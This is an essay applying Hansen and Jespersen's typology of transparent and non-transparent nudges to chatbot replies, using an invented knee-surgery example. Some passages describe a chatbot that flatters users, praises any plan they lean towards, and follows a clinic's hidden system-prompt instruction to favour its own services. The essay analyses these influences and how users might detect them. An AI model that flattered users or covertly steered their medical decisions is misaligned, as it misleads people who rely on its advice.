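# Transparent and non-transparent nudges in conversational AI

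## Nudges, two kinds of thinking, and how a chatbot acquires habits

A nudge is an attempt to influence what people do, in a predictable way, without removing any of their options or making them appreciably more expensive or difficult. A nudge is transparent if the person being nudged can work out from the nudge itself what it is for and how it works, and non-transparent if, in the situation, they can work out neither. Hansen and Jespersen drew this distinction in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013) with governments in mind, using examples such as plate sizes and road markings. It also applies to conversational AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in ordinary language. People make decisions based on these answers, and the wording, order, tone and degree of confidence of each answer can influence what they decide.

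### What counts as a nudge

The term comes from *Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The book starts from choice architecture, the setting in which a person makes a decision, including details the person never notices. Anyone who arranges that setting is a choice architect, knowingly or not, such as a doctor who describes two treatments to a patient or an official who lays out a ballot paper. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) later described this setting as one whose features, "noticed and unnoticed", can influence decisions.

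The book's example is a school cafeteria. The food has to go somewhere, and according to the book, pupils take more of what is at eye level. Putting fruit there is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban removes an option.

Thaler and Sunstein defined a nudge as any aspect of the choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. Hansen and Jespersen point out that it would include a 10,000-volt shock, because people respond to pain as well as to money. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch had already proposed a fix in 2010, adding that a nudge must not appreciably increase the time, trouble or social sanctions involved in choosing the alternatives. Hansen and Jespersen kept that condition and made intention explicit by defining a nudge as an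 *attempt* to influence behaviour.

Thaler and Sunstein insisted on this because of the book's best-known argument, that no design is neutral. The director of a school cafeteria has to arrange the food somehow. Placing it at random would leave some schools with less healthy meals than others. The director can't simply copy what pupils would pick "on their own" either, because their picks depend on the arrangement. They conclude that influence is unavoidable and that opposition to nudging is therefore "a literal non-starter".

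Hansen and Jespersen accept that settings inevitably influence people, but deny that this justifies influencing them deliberately. Someone who rearranges a setting to change what people do takes on a responsibility that accidental influence does not involve. They compare this to death, since the fact that everyone must die some day does not justify killing anyone. They also reject the defence that people remain free to choose otherwise. Policy-makers use nudges where people tend not to act on their considered preferences, so that freedom may mean little in practice. According to *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016), the legal scholar Gregory Mitchell had gone further in 2005, denying that steering people for their own good through the framing of choices is inevitable.

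The argument that no design is neutral applies better to some chatbot behaviors than to others. A reply that discusses two treatments must mention one first, but it does not have to compliment the person who asked.

The definition also leaves open whose interests a nudge serves. Thaler signs copies of the book with "nudge for good", which implies that not every nudge is benevolent. Thaler and Sunstein use the term libertarian paternalism for the separate doctrine that institutions should steer people towards what they would themselves judge better while leaving them free to refuse. Hansen argued in 2016 that the book's definition makes it easy to confuse the behavioural concept with the political doctrine, and he proposed a new one that covers attempts to influence judgement as well as choice and behaviour. Including judgement suits chatbots, because users often come away with an opinion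 and act on it much later, if at all.

Hausman and Welch wrote of influencing "choice", but Hansen and Jespersen write of "behaviour", because much behaviour involves no choosing. Hansen and Jespersen rely on dual process theory, a psychological account of two kinds of thinking. Automatic thinking, often called System 1, is fast, effortless and largely unconscious; it keeps a person breathing. Reflective thinking, or System 2, is slow, deliberate and effortful; a person uses it when deciding to hold their breath while passing a bad smell. The two interact, since automatic thinking registers the smell and so prompts the decision. Because reflective thinking starts from what automatic thinking has picked up, a change in wording or layout can alter a careful decision as well as a careless one. Psychologists dispute how cleanly the two kinds separate, but Hansen and Jespersen sort nudges into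 four types by which kind of thinking they engage and whether they are transparent.

### How a chatbot comes by its habits

In a cafeteria, somebody decides where the fruit goes, but it is harder to say who made the choices in a particular chatbot reply, because nobody writes the replies. A chatbot runs on a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and code that uses them to predict text. Engineers set the parameters by training the model, and most of a chatbot's manner comes from that training.

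A chatbot's model is first trained to predict words in text. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." The model's early guesses are largely random, but training repeatedly adjusts its parameters by small amounts, and the guesses improve over millions of sentences. Although this stage doesn't teach the model to give advice, the model picks up the manner of the text along with its grammar and facts. If most articles about knees discuss surgery first, or describe it by its success rate, a model that predicts such articles well will tend to do the same. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that its models also learn some of the biases in the text.

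A model that only continues text makes a poor assistant because it may well respond to a question with more questions. The company therefore trains it further on human judgements. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that human reviewers rated possible outputs for a range of example inputs, following written guidelines. Some guidelines were specific, such as an instruction not to complete requests for illegal content, and others were broad, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". Engineers commonly then adjust the model's parameters to make replies like the highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI compared the process to training a dog, and because it could not foresee every question, it relied on the model to generalise from the rated examples.

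Generalising from reviewers' ratings can give a model habits nobody specified. Suppose that reviewers give slightly higher marks to replies that open with a kind word. The model will become more likely to open that way, even if the guidelines never mention kindness, and even on subjects no reviewer saw. Hedging could spread the same way, so that a guideline written for political controversies makes replies about knees more guarded. OpenAI named the reviewers' demographic make-up as another possible source of bias, and called any political biases that emerge from the process "bugs, not features". This is a company's 2023 description of its own product, but the process it describes could easily produce unintended behaviour.

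The current help page adds two sources of training data. OpenAI now lists users, along with human trainers and researchers, as people whose material it may train on, and it increasingly uses synthetic data, which its own models help generate. An older model's manner could pass to its successor through synthetic data, though it is hard to judge from outside how much does.

A trained behaviour, then, is a regular tendency in a model's replies that comes from its training and not from the user's request.

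Two further influences add text to the model's input without changing its parameters. The first is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company running the chatbot gives the model, usually out of the user's sight. It may set the chatbot's name, tone and answer length, and the subjects it should avoid. The company running the chatbot may not be the one that trained the model. For example, a chain of clinics could license a model and instruct it to mention the chain's own services early. The second influence is memory, which is specific to each user. Some chatbots store notes from earlier conversations, such as "runs marathons" or "prefers short answers", and the software can add those notes to the input when the user asks something new. Two people who type the same question may then get different advice, and neither sees the other's.

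Even one person can get different replies to the same question, which OpenAI attributes to randomness in how the software chooses words. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software draws one. If the candidates for the gap in OpenAI's sentence were "right" with a probability of 0.7, "around" with 0.2 and "back" with 0.1 (invented numbers), the software would draw "right" about seventy times in a hundred runs. Each word drawn also changes the probabilities for the next, so a small difference early on can lead to a different paragraph.

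A trained behaviour is therefore a matter of frequency. A model that puts the operation first in seven replies out of ten has the habit, but about three users in ten will get a reply without it.

### The operation or physiotherapy

Suppose a woman with a painful knee, whose surgeon has offered to operate, asks a chatbot, "Should I have the operation or try physiotherapy first?" The reply below is invented, including its figure, and is not medical advice.

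> I'm sorry you're dealing with this. A sore knee wears anyone down. The operation has a strong record, and about 80 in 100 people have less pain a year later. You could try physiotherapy first, but it takes months of regular exercise, and some people need the operation anyway. Every knee is different, so you may want to talk this over with your surgeon. You're asking exactly the right question.

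All four habits are in it, and in each case a different reply would have fitted the same facts.

| Habit | In the invented reply | A reply that fits the same facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | The operation appears by its successes ("about 80 in 100 people have less pain"), physiotherapy by its effort and its failures | "About 20 in 100 people have as much pain as before, or more, a year later"; physiotherapy appears by the people who never need surgery |
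| Ordering | The operation comes first, physiotherapy second | Physiotherapy comes first |
| Hedging | "Could", "some people", "may be worth"; no hedge on "a strong record" | "The operation may help you, but results differ from knee to knee" |
| Tone | Sympathy at the start, praise at the end | No remark about her or her question |

She can still choose physiotherapy, and the reply makes it no slower or more expensive, so all four habits meet the part of the definition of a nudge that requires leaving options open. It is much less clear whether anyone attempted to influence her choice. The operation may come first because medical articles usually put it first, or because reviewers liked replies that open with the more decisive treatment. A clinic may have requested that order in the system prompt, or the chatbot may have a stored note that she wants to be running again by spring. The order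 may also be due to random sampling, in which case the next person may read about physiotherapy first. The words on her screen could be identical in every case.

Of these, only the clinic's instruction is plainly a nudge in Hansen and Jespersen's sense. A company that never noticed its model's habit influenced her by accident. A company that measured the habit and kept it is harder to classify, because it made a deliberate choice but perhaps was not trying to steer anyone toward surgery.

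She knows nothing of this history when she reads the reply and has to decide about her knee. Which of these influences could she have detected: the framing, the order, the hedges or the tone?

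## Hansen and Jespersen's four types of nudge

Hansen and Jespersen ask two questions about any nudge. One is whether the person being nudged, such as the woman with the painful knee, could have detected the influence. The other is whether the nudge engages the person's reflective thinking or works through automatic thinking alone. They arrived at both questions by examining the common charge that nudging manipulates people's choices, considering the word "choice" first and then "manipulate".

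### From a charge of manipulation to two questions

In 2008, the philosopher Luc Bovens argued that rearranging a cafeteria manipulates people's choices through the way it presents the options, and that such techniques "work best in the dark". If he is right, nudging fits badly with democratic government, which is supposed to let people deliberate and choose for themselves.

Hansen and Jespersen argue that much of the behaviour nudges change is not choice. They draw on a distinction from the philosophical theory of action between what a person does and what merely happens to them. Someone who weighs several options and takes one has made a choice, but someone who blinks when a ball flies at their face has not, even though they might have managed to keep their eyes open. Covering one's mouth when coughing is not a choice in this sense either, and neither is an expert's spotting the right move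 in chess, because the expert does it without deliberating. Hansen and Jespersen therefore reserve "choice" for behaviour that results from reflective thinking. They hold that every nudge acts on automatic thinking, and that only some nudges go on to change what the person then deliberates about.

The distinction matters because people are responsible for their choices. In notes for a Paris conference, Hansen (2017) pointed out that manipulating a person into a choice also leaves that person responsible for it. A patient who picks an operation is responsible for that decision, while a diner who eats less from a smaller plate has not made one.

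In its technical sense, "manipulate" means changing a cause to get an effect, as an engineer does with a valve. The critics mean it in the psychological sense, of using underhanded, deceptive or even abusive tactics. To find out when that sense applies, Hansen and Jespersen turn to Thaler and Sunstein's writing on openness. Thaler and Sunstein rely on John Rawls's principle that a government should adopt no policy it could not defend publicly to its citizens. Yet they would object to subliminal advertising even if the advertiser announced it beforehand, because such influence is "invisible and thus impossible to monitor".

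That is a stricter standard than Rawls's, and as a general rule it would forbid nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend. One is a set of stripes across Lake Shore Drive in Chicago that makes drivers feel they are speeding up as they approach a dangerous curve. Few drivers will work out how the stripes affect them. The rule would also create a dilemma for choice architects. A cafeteria director who knows how every arrangement of the food affects people would break the rule by using that knowledge and neglect the pupils' health by ignoring it.

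Hansen and Jespersen keep visibility as a criterion but use it to sort nudges rather than ban them. Their test of transparency is close to what Bovens calls token transparency. The person must be able to see through the nudge from the nudge itself, not from reading about it later in a newspaper. Their wording for non-transparent nudges is looser. The person "cannot reconstruct either the intention or the means", which could mean that they can reconstruct neither or that they fail to reconstruct at least one. Since there are only two categories, a nudge whose means are visible but whose purpose is hidden counts as non-transparent, because it fails the test for transparency.

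Hansen later added that a nudge is transparent only if people can also tell who is behind it. A patient might notice that a chatbot's reply favours surgery and guess that somebody wants to sell operations. If she blames the company that trained the model, when a chain of clinics wrote the instruction to favour surgery, the nudge is non-transparent under the revised definition.

### The four cells

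Together, the two questions give a table with four cells. The labels in quotation marks are Hansen and Jespersen's own, and one of their examples follows each label.

| | Transparent | Non-transparent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflective (System 2) | "Transparent facilitation of consistent choice": a fly in a urinal | "Manipulation of choice": slanted accounts of medical risks |
| Automatic (System 1) | "Transparent influence (technical manipulation) of behavior": calming music on a plane | "Non-transparent manipulation of behavior": smaller plates |

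Hansen and Jespersen's standard example of a transparent reflective nudge is the image of a fly inside a urinal. A man's eyes are always searching the scene in front of him, and the fly catches them. He then notices what he is doing and makes a small, conscious decision about where to aim. He can see that somebody put the fly there and why, so he can also refuse. They imagine a reader of *Spiked*, a libertarian website hostile to nudging, aiming at the wall in protest. They admit that nobody has checked this account in a brain scanner. Other examples of this type are the words "look right" on London streets and a driving-licence form on which applicants have to answer "yes", "no" or "undecided" about donating their organs. They call the choice "consistent" because such nudges prompt people to act on preferences they already hold.

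The calming music that airlines play during boarding is a transparent automatic nudge. Most passengers relax without thinking about it. Those who do think about it can easily tell what the music is for, but noticing does not prevent the effect. Two other nudges of this type use words. Danish city trains announce "on time" when they are punctual, so that passengers remember the good days as well as the delays. The sentence "you are now breathing manually" makes readers take over their own breathing before they have decided whether to.

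Hansen and Jespersen's main example of a non-transparent reflective nudge is framing medical risks so that a patient leans towards one treatment. They think only very cautious or suspicious people will notice it. They put several commercial tricks in the same type, such as leaving the lid off an ice-cream freezer so that customers crave what they see, or having people queue outside a shop so that passers-by think the goods are worth having. They consider this type the most controversial of the four, because the patient reasons her way to a decision that somebody else has prepared and then bears full responsibility for it.

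Smaller plates are the usual example of a non-transparent automatic nudge. People fill the plate they have and then finish what is on it, without deciding how much to eat. Hansen and Jespersen cite research finding that changing from 12-inch to 10-inch plates cuts the calories people serve and eat by 22%. Cafeterias that remove trays to reduce wasted food rely on similar habits. Another nudge of this type works through expectations. A company announces a longer wait than it expects so that customers are pleasantly surprised.

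The authors attach different duties to each cell, and the demands are heaviest where a nudge manipulates choice.

### Why a printer differs from an organ register

A default is whatever happens if a person does nothing. Setting an office printer to print on both sides changes a default, and so does switching organ donation from opt-in to opt-out. Hansen and Jespersen call the printer setting transparent and the organ-donation rule non-transparent, although neither requires anyone to think.

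Hansen and Jespersen separate the printer default from the organ donation default by whether people are bound to notice the consequences. An office worker who picks up a sheet printed on both sides can guess that somebody wants to save paper, and can change the setting for the next job. A citizen whom the law has just made a donor sees no change in daily life, because the rule takes effect only after death. Hansen and Jespersen remark that hardly anyone outside the field of organ donation has thought much about what the default does. The form that requires an answer has the same aim as the opt-out register but sits in the opposite corner of the table, so a nudge's type depends on its design and not on its subject.

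People may notice a transparent nudge only after it has affected them. Road planners in Philadelphia marked illusions of speed bumps on half a mile of road where drivers averaged 38 miles an hour, 13 above the limit. A month later the average was 23. Drivers brake automatically and recognise the illusion as soon as they have passed it, which is enough for Hansen and Jespersen to count it as transparent. The delay does no harm on a road or at a printer, because the person will meet the same nudge again and can respond differently. But recognising a slanted account of an operation would be of little use to a patient who had already had the operation.

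### Why framing counts as reflective

Framing belongs in the automatic row only if the person does not go on to deliberate about the behaviour in question. The wording works through involuntary associations, but if every nudge acts on automatic thinking, that is not enough to put framing in this row.

In the invented reply about the knee, the woman reads that about 80 in 100 people have less pain a year after the operation. The words "less pain" automatically make her think of relief and success. She then weighs those associations against months of exercise, perhaps carefully and without mistakes. If the reply had mentioned the other 20 instead, she could have reasoned just as well from a gloomier starting point. The nudge supplies a premise that she uses in her own reasoning. A smaller plate works differently, because the diner draws no conclusion about how much to eat.

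Thinking harder protects readers from framing only if they also question the premise. Readers with no reason to suspect the premise will think about the decision instead.

### Nudges that change cells

Hansen and Jespersen concede that some nudges are hard to place, fall into grey zones or "wander between categories" as their effects unfold. Their own examples show the difficulty. They class leaving the lid off the ice-cream freezer as reflective, and rearranging a cafeteria so that people head for the salad before the meat as automatic. Both make one food easier to see or reach. Ice-cream customers may be more likely to stop and think, but some surely buy without thinking, and some cafeteria customers deliberate over salad.

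Whether a nudge is transparent can also change as people learn. Once residents of the Philadelphia street know that the bumps are only markings, they will stop braking for them and may then decide each day how fast to drive. Knowledge also differs between people, and Hansen accepts that the same nudge can be transparent to one audience and not to another, so he describes transparency as an empirical matter. A nurse on an orthopaedic ward might easily think of the missing 20 patients, while the woman with the knee does not. Each cell therefore describes a nudge as a particular person meets it at a particular moment, and assigning "framing" or "defaults" to a single cell is a guess about typical people.

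### The food studies

The example of smaller plates comes from the research of Brian Wansink, who ran the Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University. Hansen and Jespersen use his research for "a long series of examples" of non-transparent automatic nudges. They also mention tall, slim glasses that reduce how much people drink, and an experiment with soup bowls that refilled themselves through a hidden tube. People with those bowls ate 73% more than people with ordinary ones.

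In September 2018, three journals in the *JAMA* group retracted six of Wansink's papers. Cornell had told the journals that it could not vouch for the results without the original data, according to BuzzFeed News' *Cornell University Food Scientist Brian Wansink Just Had Six More Studies Retracted*. Wansink said that independent analysts had confirmed his findings and that his team had thrown away the paper questionnaires after copying them into spreadsheets. He resigned the same month, after a university investigation found that he had used "problematic statistical techniques". The Cornell Daily Sun's *Food Science Researcher Brian Wansink Faces Two More Retractions* (2018) reported that he had 15 retractions by October.

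One of the six retracted *JAMA* papers, Wansink and Cheney's *Super Bowls* (2005), bears directly on the plate example. It reported that people serve themselves more food, and eat more, when the serving bowls are large. Hansen and Jespersen instead cite a 2004 review article, Wansink's book *Mindless Eating* and a *BMJ* paper on glasses. None of these was among the six, but all came from the same researcher and laboratory.

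A retraction need not mean that a finding is false, as The Conversation's *Retraction of a journal article doesn't make its findings false* argued in his case. The soup bowl finding has held up best in other researchers' work. Critics had found numbers in the original article that could not be right, and *Did that bottomless soup bowl experiment ever happen* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, questioned whether the experiment took place, partly because such a bowl would be hard to build. Lopez and colleagues built one and, in 2024, published a replication whose plan they had registered in advance. FORRT's *Bottomless Bowls*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the result as a success. People ate 32% more from the refilling bowls, which is less than half the original effect.

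The evidence on glasses is mixed. *Shape of glass and amount of alcohol poured* (Wansink and van Ittersum, 2005) compared short, wide glasses with tall, slender ones, using 198 students and 86 bartenders. The review *Glassware design and drinking behaviours* describes a later laboratory study that found no evidence that shape affected how much people poured, and another that found people poured 12% more wine into wider glasses of the same capacity. Researchers also disagree about plates, and many studies find that smaller ones make no difference.

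The classification does not depend on the exact percentages, and the automatic, non-transparent cell would still contain the organ-donation default if every food study failed. But Hansen and Jespersen classed the plates as non-transparent because of another claim they took from Wansink, that people rarely notice such influences and find them hard to believe when somebody points them out. The soup replication shows how refilling bowls affect people who don't notice them, but not how many people would notice, because Lopez and colleagues left out of their analysis anyone who had seen the tube or the holes in the table.

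### Are there really two kinds of thinking?

The rows of the table depend on dual process theory, which distinguishes two kinds of thinking. Hansen and Jespersen contrast them by how fast and effortful the thinking is, whether it is conscious, whether the person controls it, and whether it proceeds by association or by deduction.

The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh criticised lists like this in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). The theory assumes that the features come in two bundles, so that a fast process will also be unconscious and uncontrolled. Melnikoff and Bargh argued that researchers had hardly tested this assumption and that processes often combine features from both bundles. For example, a chess player who spots the right move at a glance finds it quickly and without effort, which are automatic features, but she was looking for a move on purpose and knows that she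 has found one. If such mixtures are common, sorting behaviour into two types will often be arbitrary.

The best reply is to give up the bundles of features and keep one difference. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, two leading dual process theorists, had already done this in 2013. They defined reflective thinking by its use of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, and treated speed and the other features as things that usually accompany it. Hansen made a similar concession in 2017 when he denied that automatic means unconscious. He noted that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one, and that someone who knows about this habit can notice it happening and reject the result.

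The reply is good enough for the table, which only requires deciding whether the person deliberated about the behaviour that the nudge changed. But it blurs the line between the rows, because deliberation comes in degrees, and Hansen and Jespersen offer no test for where a given nudge falls. The columns are unaffected, because the question of whether somebody can work out what a nudge is for makes sense however many kinds of thinking the mind has.

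### When the nudge is a piece of prose

A plate's size can make a diner eat less even if he ignores the plate, but a chatbot's reply has no effect until somebody reads it. People who ask for advice usually read it to make up their minds, so most influences in a reply affect the decision as premises. The woman can reason from the success rate, from which treatment comes first, and from a hedge on one option but not the other. An intended influence of this kind belongs in the reflective row, and Hansen and Jespersen call it manipulation of choice if she can't recognise it.

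Some effects of prose could still be automatic. Sympathy at the start of a reply may calm a worried reader as music calms passengers, whether or not she thinks about why it is there. Regular praise might work like the "on time" announcements, and after hundreds of friendly replies a user could come to trust the chatbot without deciding to. A bold heading draws the eye before the reader has judged whether it deserves attention. These effects can also influence later decisions. A calmer or more trusting patient may well reason differently about surgery, so an influence that begins as automatic can end up in the reflective row.

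Text that the user does not read closely is the best match to the plate. Suppose the woman asks the chatbot to write to her surgeon, and it drafts a message accepting the operation. If she sends it after a glance, the draft has worked as a default. That default resembles the printer if she is bound to notice what she has agreed to before the surgeon books a date, and the organ register otherwise.

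The type of nudge can also depend on the stakes. Someone who asks what to cook tonight and makes the first dish on the list has probably not deliberated, but the same person might spend a week considering a list of medical treatments. The same way of ordering a list could therefore be an automatic nudge in one conversation and a reflective one in the next.

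## What it takes to see through an influence

Whether the woman with the painful knee could have detected an influence depends on which facts she would have to detect. *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of fact about a nudge. An environmental fact describes the setting, and she can see that the operation comes first in the reply. An effect fact describes what the setting does to people's decisions, and she may not know that readers choose the operation more often when it comes first. A nudger fact concerns whoever is responsible for the setting, and she cannot tell from her screen whether somebody put the operation first knowing that effect and wanting it.

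Philosophers disagree about how many of these facts must be open to her, and about how she should be able to learn them.

### From a willingness to explain to a visible nudge

Rawls's publicity principle, which Thaler and Sunstein rely on, is the least demanding standard. A government that is ready to defend its policy in public can comply without disclosing it, so it could steer citizens for years without their knowledge. Hausman and Welch thought this too weak and wanted governments to inform people of attempts to shape their choices, even where this makes the attempts less effective. Sunstein later went beyond the original principle too, calling for public scrutiny of nudges in advance where feasible.

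Announcing that a kind of influence is in use does not by itself let people recognise it when it happens. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) gives an invented example. A government wants people with poor diets to eat better, so it splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme they watch, too briefly for anyone to notice. Even if the government announced that it uses subliminal images, viewers would never know when they had seen one. Bovens calls this general openness about a kind of influence type transparency. Token transparency means that a person can recognise the particular instance when it happens. A cafeteria could provide it with a billboard beside the food, explaining that people tend to take what they come to first and that the healthier snacks are therefore at the front.

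Bovens asked only for token transparency "in principle", meaning that a watchful person could identify the intention behind an arrangement and raise the alarm if the government went too far. He did not insist on the billboard because he expected nudges to lose force once people had read it. Subliminal images fail his test, since watching harder does not help people detect them. He considered leaving detection to experts with special equipment but decided against it, because a majority can vote for a government that nudges, and he wanted the people who voted against it to be able to unmask each nudge for themselves.

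Hansen and Jespersen also ask what a person could work out, but they mean the person being nudged, who should recognise the intention and the means as a result of the nudge itself. Bovens means someone who has decided to be watchful. These two standards can give different results. A reader who checks every medical text for missing patients might see through the success rate in the knee reply, while the woman, who only wanted advice, does not. Bovens never explained how watchful his person must be. The political philosopher Andreas Schmidt later proposed that she should need no more than reasonable effort and understanding, but it is still hard to say what counts as reasonable.

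These standards require very different things of the chain of clinics that tells its chatbot to mention its own services early. If the chain is prepared to defend the instruction publicly, it satisfies the publicity principle even if it tells no patients. A line in the terms of use saying that the chatbot may highlight the chain's services would give type transparency. Neither would help the woman tell whether the operation came first in this reply because of the instruction.

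### How watchful is watchful?

Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, try to supply what Bovens left out. They first distinguish nudges by when people can notice them. People see some nudges coming, such as the fly in the urinal or a traffic-light label on food, and can sidestep them. They notice others, such as a pothole painted on a road or a default in an insurance contract, only once the nudge has worked. Most people do not recognise still others, such as framing, even afterwards. Ivanković and Engelen say that falling for a nudge even once is too often when buying a house, and the same seems to be true of a knee operation.

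Ivanković and Engelen then compare four ideas of what a watchful public would look like. The first takes an ordinary person with no training as the standard, so choice architects could use only nudges that almost anybody would notice. They find this too strict because they think some less visible nudges do people good. The second is to train everybody to spot every nudge. That would be expensive, and it might not work for framing, since the psychologists Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found that careful thinkers remain susceptible to it. Constant vigilance would also defeat one purpose of nudges, which is to let people make minor choices without much thought. The third is to rely on expert whistleblowers, but lay people would then depend on them entirely and might be overwhelmed by warnings if nudges became very common.

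Ivanković and Engelen propose that people should be able to become alert when they need to, without being alert all the time. They name four conditions for this: basic education about mental shortcuts and biases, a public registry of the nudges a government uses, public debate about the aims of those nudges, and enough experts to catch any the government has not announced.

Ivanković and Engelen wrote this with governments in mind, and only part of it carries over to chatbots. Users do not elect the company that trains a model, and a registry would have to list habits of the model that the company may not have discovered. Education and expert scrutiny transfer more easily, though Ivanković and Engelen doubt that education is enough for framing. They expect that even well-informed citizens with a registry of health nudges would struggle to detect a physician's framing, and they look to health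 experts for help.

Ivanković and Engelen also discuss what would make somebody alert to an influence, drawing on the philosopher Yashar Saghai, who argued that people with strong, settled preferences are likely to notice when something pulls against them. The woman with the knee problem asked because she has no settled preference between an operation and physiotherapy.

### Resisting without noticing

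One reason for wanting transparent nudges is that it helps people hold the nudger to account. De Marco and Douglas examine a different reason, which is that nobody can easily resist what they cannot notice. They assemble the argument from claims that several philosophers have made or come close to making:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
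3. A person can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.

It follows that a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

Most defenders of the claim about permissibility hold a milder version, on which difficulty in resisting a nudge is a strong reason against it but does not rule it out. The claim linking awareness to transparency is nearly true by definition if "transparent" means, as it does for Hansen and Jespersen, that the person could easily become aware of the nudge, but it is false if "transparent" means that the nudge has been disclosed. An expert such as Cass Sunstein could notice how a cafeteria had arranged its food without being told.

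Saghai gave the fullest account of the claim that easy resistance requires awareness. On his view, a person can easily resist an influence if she has the capacity to become aware of the pressure and to inhibit the urge it triggers, and if nothing in her circumstances makes those capacities hard to use.

De Marco and Douglas reject this with an example. Giovanni, a chief executive, wants his staff to buy the expensive, unhealthy snacks in the company cafeteria. He orders the cafeteria workers to put them at eye level and tells none of the office staff. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, looks for and takes something healthier. He doesn't know that where food is placed affects people's choices, and he could not easily find out. De Marco and Douglas say he still resisted the nudge easily.

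An objector might say that Jacob resisted nothing, because he felt no pull and made no effort. But his colleague Liliana, who is on a diet, does feel tempted, partly because of where the food is. She reminds herself why she is dieting and that one exception makes the next one easier, and then she walks to the till. If Jacob's case fails because he made no effort, and Liliana's fails because she made some, it is hard to see what would count as easy resistance. Someone might still object that Liliana overcame the craving without undoing the nudge's effect on it. De Marco and Douglas therefore have her imagine the chocolate pudding as mud, which weakens the craving itself, though she still knows nothing about Giovanni's scheme.

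A harder objection is that resisting a nudge means intending to defy it, which requires knowing about it. De Marco and Douglas reply that this kind of resistance would hardly matter morally. Suppose a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level, and a diner who came for cake easily reaches down and takes some. On this definition, if she could not easily have found out about the arrangement, she could not easily have resisted it, and the cafeteria would have wronged her or come close to it. De Marco and Douglas find that hard to believe. They count it as resistance whenever someone exposed to a nudge intentionally does something that goes against the nudger's aim, as when an applicant for a driving licence thinks for a few seconds and opts out of organ donation.

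De Marco and Douglas also doubt the weaker claim that visible nudges *tend* to be easier to resist. An employer might enrol its staff in a pension scheme by default and tell them that it did so to raise their savings. Some employees could take this as advice from people who know more than they do, and become less likely to opt out. De Marco and Douglas regard such cases, and the limited research in which disclosing a nudge did not make it less effective, as weak evidence against the claim. They expect visibility to make some nudges easier to resist but not others.

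Jacob and Liliana do refute the general claim. But each of them arrives at the counter with a goal that already settles what to eat, and Giovanni's scheme does not change what they know about food. Nobody comes to believe that chocolate pudding is healthy because it stands at eye level. The woman with the knee wants less pain, but that goal does not determine a treatment, and she asked the chatbot to learn which one would help. If the reply makes the operation look better than the evidence warrants, acting on her goal will lead her to go along with the influence, and she has nothing like Liliana's diet to remind herself of.

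A narrower claim therefore still holds. If an influence changes the beliefs a person would need in order to resist it, and she has no other source for them, she cannot easily resist it unless she can notice that something is missing or slanted. A patient who has already ruled out surgery is in Jacob's position and can ignore the framing without noticing it. If a patient is undecided but her surgeon has given her a leaflet with both outcomes, she can correct the impression without suspecting the chatbot. Visibility matters most to people who are undecided and rely on what the chatbot tells them, and they are presumably the people who most often ask for advice.

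The woman also has to notice less than Hansen and Jespersen's test requires. Learning about the 20 patients in 100 who had no less pain would be enough to correct her reasoning, whoever left them out. She needs to know who left them out only to decide whom to blame or whether to trust the chatbot next time.

### One reply out of many

A diner who wonders about the fruit at eye level can look down and see the cakes, but the woman cannot see the reply that would have opened with physiotherapy, because the software never produced it. This is a handicap because every effect fact is a comparison between what people choose in one setting and what they would have chosen in another. To find the influence, she must imagine the other reply or obtain one. The difficulty of doing this varies, so it is useful to distinguish four levels of visibility.

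| Level | What detecting it takes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible in the reply | A careful reading of the single reply | "You're asking exactly the right question", which is praise and has no bearing on her knee |
| Visible by comparison | A few replies side by side | She writes in one conversation that she is leaning towards surgery and in another that she is leaning towards physiotherapy, and each time the chatbot calls her plan the better one |
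| Visible in aggregate | Statistics over many replies | The operation comes first in seven replies out of ten |
| Visible only to the developer | The system prompt, the training records or the model's internal workings | The clinics' instruction to mention their own services early |

The levels describe what a careful person could detect, which may be much more than people actually detect. For example, the chatbot's agreement with her plan looks like an honest opinion until she sees it agree with the opposite plan too. To see that, she has to think of asking about the opposite plan, and do so in a new conversation so that her first message doesn't affect the second answer.

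The number of replies needed to detect an influence determines whether a patient can find it by comparing replies herself or whether it shows only in aggregate. Suppose she asks her question in ten new conversations and the operation comes first in seven. A chatbot that put each treatment first equally often would still put the operation first seven or more times in about 17% of such tests, so she has learned very little. If the operation came first in 70 of 100 replies, she could be confident of a tendency, because an even-handed chatbot would reach 70 or more in only about one in 25,000 tests. A weaker tendency, such as 55 replies in 100, would take roughly 800 replies to detect reliably by the usual statistical conventions. It could still affect many patients if enough of them asked, but hardly anybody would run that test to decide how to treat one knee.

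The influence and the intention behind it can also be visible at different levels. If the chatbot names one of the chain's clinics in its first sentence, the woman sees the name and can guess why it is there. If the chatbot is instead instructed to discuss surgery first, statistics over many replies would reveal the pattern, but only the system prompt would show that somebody had requested it.

### Whose intention?

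Before the woman can reconstruct an intention, there has to be one, and a chatbot's manner can come from at least three places.

The company may have published its intention, as OpenAI did with its 2023 guideline on controversial topics. A user who knows the guideline and gets a guarded answer about a tax reform can make a good guess at the reason. Publishing the guideline provides type transparency, and it makes token transparency possible for the few people who read such documents. It does not quite meet Hansen and Jespersen's criterion, because the user relies on prior reading. The guess may also be wrong, since training can make answers guarded for other reasons.

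The intention may instead be in a hidden system prompt. This is the clearest case of a nudge in chat, but often the hardest to confirm, because even a user who suspects it cannot read the prompt.

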